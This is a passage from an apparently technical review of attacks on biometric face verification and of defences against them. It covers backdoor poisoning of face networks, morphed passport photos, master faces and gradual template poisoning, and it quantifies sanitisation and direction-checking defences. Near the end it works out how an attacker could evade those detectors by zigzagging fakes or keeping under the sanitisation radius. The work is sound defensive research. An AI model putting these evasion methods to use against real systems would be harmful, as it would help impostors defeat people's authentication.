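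Enrolling again does not help if the attacker has poisoned the network itself. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021), Guo, Tondi and Barni trained a network to decide whether two photographs show the same person. In a small share of the training pairs, they replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same person". The network learned to match the attacker's face with any other face, including those of people who enrolled later.

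The researchers used their own faces as the attacker's and tested the network on 5,749 people who were not in its training data. When 1% of the training pairs were poisoned, a single photograph of the attacker matched between 56% and 79% of these people, depending on the photograph. At 3% it matched between 85% and 98%, and with three attempts the attacker could impersonate about 99%. Accuracy on normal pairs fell slightly, from 94.5% to between 93.1% and 94.4%.

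The attacker altered 1% of the training pairs, or over 200,000 of more than 20 million, though these used only ten photographs of the attacker's face. Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, such as a company that trains and sells the network, so someone who can only stand in front of a camera cannot carry out this attack.

Recent work extends such backdoors to other parts of a login system. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) targets the network that checks whether a face is live. After training on the poisoned data, the network accepts a particular kind of fake as live. An attacker could then use printed faces again, which would remove one obstacle to the 2012 attack. Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues (2026) plant short patterns in a small fraction of the training data for systems that recognise people by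 how they use their phones.

Other researchers poison the recognition network with images that look harmless. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) adds 500 training images with a faintly blended pattern that activates the backdoor, in order to test a way of finding backdoors. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes hiding the features of the attacker's face in an image of the victim.

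### Faces that match several people without poisoning a network

A morphed passport photograph also lets two people use one identity. Somebody blends their faces into one picture, and one of them applies for a passport with it. If the blend resembles both people closely enough, an automatic gate will accept either of them as the holder. Unlike the Master Key backdoor, which corrupts the network without altering any enrolled image, this attack corrupts only a single enrolled image.

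In feature space, a morph resembles a bridge point. If two people's FaceNet vectors are at right angles, a vector of length 1 halfway between them is about 0.77 from each. In the experiments by Lovisotto and colleagues, the acceptance threshold for a single stored image was a distance of 0.90, so both people would match a stored morph. This is the ideal case, because blending the pixels of two photographs may not produce the halfway vector, and each person's appearance varies.

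Other attackers design faces that match more than one person. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) generates images that match one chosen group of people, avoid matching another, and still look like a single person to the human eye. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) uses queries to a system to find "master faces", which together match as many templates as possible. Master faces need no backdoor and exploit the way real templates cluster in some parts of feature space. The attack was tested with digital images rather than physical faces.

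### Template updating in products

Whether the glasses attack could work on a real device depends on how the device updates its templates. Not every product updates them as freely as Face ID and Touch ID. According to a 2017 document cited by Lovisotto and colleagues, Windows Hello prompts the user for a PIN or password before updating the template. In the notes to their published code, Lovisotto and Eberz also name Apple's voice assistant Siri as a system that adds samples to a user's template.

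Their simulation never removes accepted images from the template, whereas Face ID keeps a new representation only for a limited number of matches, so a poisoned one should eventually expire. An attacker might maintain the backdoor by logging in regularly, since each accepted login could add a new representation of their face, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Nobody appears to have documented a deliberate poisoning of a face or fingerprint template in a deployed product. The closest known incident was an accident involving Samsung phones, whose fingerprint readers could pick up the texture of some screen protectors. If that texture entered the template through an update, the phone could accept a finger its owner had never enrolled.

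People have, however, tried to poison the training data of face-recognition systems to protect their privacy. According to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), users had downloaded a tool called Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021. Fawkes makes small changes to a person's photographs before they go online, so that a system trained on them learns misleading features and fails to recognise unaltered pictures of that person. Its users face the same difficulty as an attacker who uses coloured glasses against an unknown network, because they have to design the changes on networks they can access and hope that the changes also work on others.

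## Defences for template updating and enrolment

A defender can act before the system accepts a sample, when it updates the template, or after the template has drifted. A defence that blocks a gradual attack may also block a genuine change in the user's face, so a fair test has to cover both.

### Checking that the face is alive

Liveness detection checks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, and not a photograph, a screen or a mask. Russu mentions eye blinking as one such sign. A reliable detector would stop the 2012 attack by rejecting the first printed face.

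*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) was the first evaluation of such software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covered 82 algorithms that work on ordinary images and video. ID R&D's algorithm missed almost none of the printed photographs and screen replays, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*.

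Realistic silicone masks were harder to detect. Only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in the mask test, according to one of the three developers in Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several algorithms improved the results. These are laboratory results from 2023, and the companies concerned publicised some of them, so they are weak evidence about current detectors and fakes.

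Even a perfect liveness detector would miss the coloured glasses used by Lovisotto and colleagues, because the face behind them is alive. It would also miss the last part of the 2012 attack, when the template is close enough for the attacker's bare face to update it. It also cannot stop an attacker from feeding images into the connection behind the camera. For that problem, Russu lists encryption combined with a timestamp or a fresh challenge, which makes old recordings useless, and smart cards that do the matching themselves.

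Lovisotto and colleagues suggest looking for the glasses directly, for example by their unusually sharp pixels, or training the recognition network on adversarial images to make it harder to mislead. They tested neither idea. A detector built for glasses might miss a pattern worn elsewhere on the face.

Liveness detection should produce few extra false alarms for users whose appearance changes, because a change such as a new beard does not make a face look less alive.

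### Checking the enrolment photograph

Morph detectors look for blended faces, such as a passport photograph that matches two people. In one edition of its evaluation, NIST found that these detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to flag 1% of genuine photographs. If a passport office received 10,000 genuine photographs and ten morphs, such a detector would flag about 100 genuine photographs and catch about one morph. NIST took the result as a sign that the technology was immature, and later algorithms may do better.

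Researchers often fix the share of morphs missed instead. *FD-MAD* (2026) measures how many genuine photographs a detector rejects when it misses 1% or 20% of morphs. *Face Re-morphing* (2026), which compares two images of a person, also limits missed morphs to 1%. These figures are not directly comparable with NIST's. A detector that rejects few genuine photographs while missing 20% of morphs might reject most genuine photographs if it could miss only 1% of morphs.

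A morph detector might flag the early fakes in the 2012 attack, since they blend the victim with the attacker. But it would not be expected to flag an ordinary photograph of the attacker, which is all that Cole and colleagues needed to poison an enrolment. The same is true of coloured glasses, which do not involve blending two photographs.

Supervised capture closes more of these gaps. If an official takes the photographs in person, the applicant cannot submit a morph or somebody else's picture, and nobody can add photographs during an upload. However, this protects enrolment but not the automatic updates that follow. A system that relies on supervised capture alone has to call users back whenever their faces change.

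### Proof of identity and slower updates

A system can also require proof of identity before it changes the template, as Windows Hello does with a PIN or password. An attacker who can only stand in front of the camera then cannot poison the template. This is a small inconvenience for users whose appearance changes, and entering the PIN can help the system adapt to their new face, as entering the passcode does with Face ID.

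The PIN is the weak point, because someone who has watched the owner type it can use it to poison the template, and may keep their access after the owner changes the PIN.

With automatic updates, the defender can still slow the attack by setting a stricter update threshold or giving new images less weight, but the template then adapts less well to the user. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, current systems generally do not use the stricter threshold, so that they can adapt to changes efficiently.

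### Stopping updates when genuine samples fail

Kloft and Laskov showed that genuine samples can hold an attacker back. Suppose that a share p of the samples comes from the attacker, and that the genuine samples still average out at the original template. Once the template has moved by x update distances, each fake moves it another 1/n forward, and each genuine sample moves it x/n back on average. The two effects balance when p = (1 − p)x, so the average displacement never exceeds

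p / (1 − p)

update distances. An attacker who supplies 20% of the samples can therefore hold the template only 0.25 update distances from its starting point, however long they continue.

This works only while the system accepts the genuine samples. As the template moves away, the system starts to refuse some of them, and they no longer pull it back. The ones it still accepts tend to lie on the attacker's side. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a protective limit. If the system refuses more than a share q of the genuine samples, it loads an earlier, safe state and temporarily stops updating. With this limit in place, the average displacement is at most

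(p + q(1 − p)) / ((1 − p)(1 − q)).

The added term q(1 − p) accounts for the accepted samples being biased towards the attacker, and the factor 1 − q accounts for the missing samples. The table gives the bound in update distances.

| Attacker's share of samples | Limit of 0.5% on refusals | Limit of 10% | Limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| One third | 0.51 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
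| 50% | 1.01 | 1.22 | 3.00 |

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on their web requests. The detector normally refused 0.1% of genuine requests, and setting the limit on such refusals at 0.5% avoided needless alarms. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on which of the 20 exploits was used. For one exploit with a predicted share of 15.2%, the simulated attack succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%.

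Attackers of face recognition systems must move the template farther, so they would need to supply a larger share of the updates. In the 2012 experiment, moving the template by half an update distance gave the attacker a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 10–20%. By the first formula, the attacker must supply a third of all updates to hold the template there.

But the bound assumes that fake and genuine samples arrive in a random mixture with fixed shares. This is plausible for a busy website, where the attacker competes with a constant stream of visitors, but much less so for a phone. Somebody who has the phone overnight can show it 20 fakes in a row, which moves a template with n = 10 by two update distances. The attack is then complete, even if the owner's 20 logins the next day bring the attacker's overall share down to half.

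The theory also assumes that the initial template accepts every genuine sample. In the 2012 system, most users' own images never reached the update threshold, so they would not have pulled the template back. The theory further assumes that the average of the genuine samples stays fixed, which leaves out the changes that template updating is meant to follow.

Applying the limit also requires measuring how many genuine samples the system refuses. Kloft and Laskov propose storing new samples, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate this with confidence. A website may collect thousands in that time, but somebody who logs in 20 times a day needs ten days to make 200 attempts, and a limit of 0.5% allows only one refusal in 200.

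Lovisotto and colleagues object that a face system has no separate set of images known to be genuine. The limit would probably not stop their own attack, which hardly increased false rejections. It might also miss an attacker who runs the 2012 attack but stops after five fakes.

Storing the samples could slow the attacker even without an estimate of the refusals. If the system waits until morning to add the 20 overnight fakes, all of them must lie within one update distance of the same old template, so together they move it by at most 0.88 update distances instead of two. A user with a new beard would only have to wait a day for the update.

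The protective limit does more harm to a user whose face has really changed. Such a change also makes the system refuse genuine images, so the limit may restore an old template and stop updating just when the user needs a new one.

### Restoring an earlier template

In *Adversarial Biometric Recognition*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015) examined how to counter poisoning of an adaptive face system. Russu describes the defence, template sanitisation, in detail. After each update, the system measures the distance between the current template and the one from k updates earlier. If the distance exceeds a threshold, d_s, the system restores the earlier template and may alert an administrator; otherwise, it keeps the current one. The idea is that genuine updates shift the template in varying directions, whereas poisoning keeps pushing it in the same direction.

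The radius d_s has to suit the speed of the attack. At full speed, k fakes move the template by kd/n, where d is the update distance. Russu therefore requires

d_s ≤ kd/n.

Strictly, d_s must be smaller than this, because a template at exactly the permitted distance still passes. For example, with n = 10, d = 1 and k = 5, a full-speed attack moves the template by 0.5 in five updates. A radius of 0.25 would catch it at the third fake, when the template has moved 0.3.

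Russu simulated 20 login attempts for one victim and one attacker with perfect knowledge. The first five were a genuine attempt, two ordinary impostor attempts and two more genuine ones, and they hardly affected the FAR or the genuine acceptance rate (GAR). Thirteen poisoning attempts followed, then two genuine ones. Without sanitisation, the FAR rose, the GAR fell and the attack succeeded. With sanitisation, the system detected the attack after four fakes and restored an earlier template, which preserved normal operation. Russu plots the two rates as curves but doesn't list their values or state the k used. The simulation included only five genuine attempts, so it provides almost no evidence about how often sanitisation would undo genuine updates.

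Russu acknowledges that an attacker can mislead this defence by placing the fakes closer to the current template, but argues that the attack would then take significantly more of them. The thesis does not test this, though the number is easy to calculate. To stay inside the sphere, the attacker can move the template by at most d_s in every k updates. Covering a distance D then takes

kD / d_s

fakes. Sanitisation therefore acts as a speed limit on steady movement in one direction, and an attacker who knows the limit can keep to it.

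A user may find this harder. Suppose a man shaves off his beard, and all his new images are at distance s from the old template. The first five updates move the template by s(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 0.41s. The table compares the slow attacker with this user for n = 10, d = 1, k = 5 and D = 2.

| Sanitisation radius | Fakes for a complete attack | Largest sudden change the template can follow |
|---|---|---|
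| No sanitisation | 20 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 0.61 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.24 |

With a radius of 0.25 and a change of 0.9, the system restores the old template at the fourth update, and does so again each time the user retries. The attacker can move the template by 2, because they choose the size of each step. Lovisotto and colleagues make a similar objection. They found that images of a person with facial hair can cluster in their own region of feature space, so a fixed sphere may block legitimate updates.

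Sanitisation may also fail to protect systems that compare a face with the closest stored image, because one accepted fake can be enough to let an attacker in. Adding an image to ten stored ones, at a distance of 0.9 from their mean, moves the mean by only about 0.08, so a check on the mean could easily miss it.

### Checking the direction of updates

Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a detector that looks at the direction of updates and ignores their size. For each new image x_i, it computes the difference from the user's current centroid, Δ_i = x_c − x_i. It then compares the differences for two consecutive updates by the cosine of the angle between them,

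cos θ = (Δ_i · Δ_{i+1}) / (‖Δ_i‖ ‖Δ_{i+1}‖).

The cosine is 1 if both images lie in the same direction from the centroid, and 0 if the directions are at right angles. Two fakes aimed at the same attacker should score high, while two genuine images usually score lower unless they share a visible change, such as the same sunglasses.

To measure how often such changes cause false alarms, the researchers sorted genuine images into sequences by age, head position, facial hair and glasses. They compared more than 1.1 million genuine updates with updates from their own attack. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the share of genuine pairs the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set so that it misses the same share of poisoning pairs.

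| What the genuine images share | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, within three years | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Head position | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All sequences together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Using the threshold for all sequences together, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second fake. At that point the systems accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time. The detector then removed the fakes from the template.

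The 99% figure is hard to reconcile with the table. Two fakes give only one angle, so with a miss rate of 5% to 8%, that share of attacks should get past the second fake. The first two fakes may be better aligned than later ones, but Lovisotto and colleagues do not explain the difference.

A defender also has to set the threshold for the network in use. When the researchers applied VGG16's threshold to ResNet-50, the detector wrongly flagged 13.9% of genuine pairs, and 27% of those with glasses.

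With a suitable threshold, the detector hinders a changing user less than a tight sanitisation sphere does. It flags about one genuine pair in 13 with FaceNet, or one in seven if the user has started wearing glasses, so it accepts most genuine updates and the template can still adapt. False alarms could be more frequent in daily use, because the experiment put each person's photographs in random order, whereas somebody who unlocks a phone several times an hour looks much the same each time.

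Lovisotto and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. The detector compares only consecutive updates, which such an attacker could exploit. If the victim logs in between two fakes and triggers an update, the detector never compares the fakes with each other.

The attacker could also zigzag. Suppose each fake lies a distance a towards the attacker's face and a distance b to one side, with the side alternating. The cosine for two consecutive fakes is then

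(a² − b²) / (a² + b²),

which is 0 when a = b. The sideways movements cancel out, and the template still advances. To stay within the update distance d, the attacker has to reduce a to about 0.71d, so an attack that took 20 fakes now takes 29. This would be harder with coloured glasses, which give the attacker less control over where the network places each image.

Combining the detector with sanitisation would not stop this attacker either. With k = 5 and a radius of 0.25, sanitisation alone forces them to halve their steps, which leaves room within the update distance for an equal sideways movement. By the same calculation, a complete attack takes 41 fakes against both defences, compared with 40 against sanitisation alone.

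That is still twice as many fakes as without any defence, but an attacker may not need to complete the attack. Moving the template by half an update distance would take about ten fakes instead of five. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues doubted that an attacker could often make more than ten attempts unnoticed, so even with both defences, an attacker with perfect knowledge might just have enough attempts.
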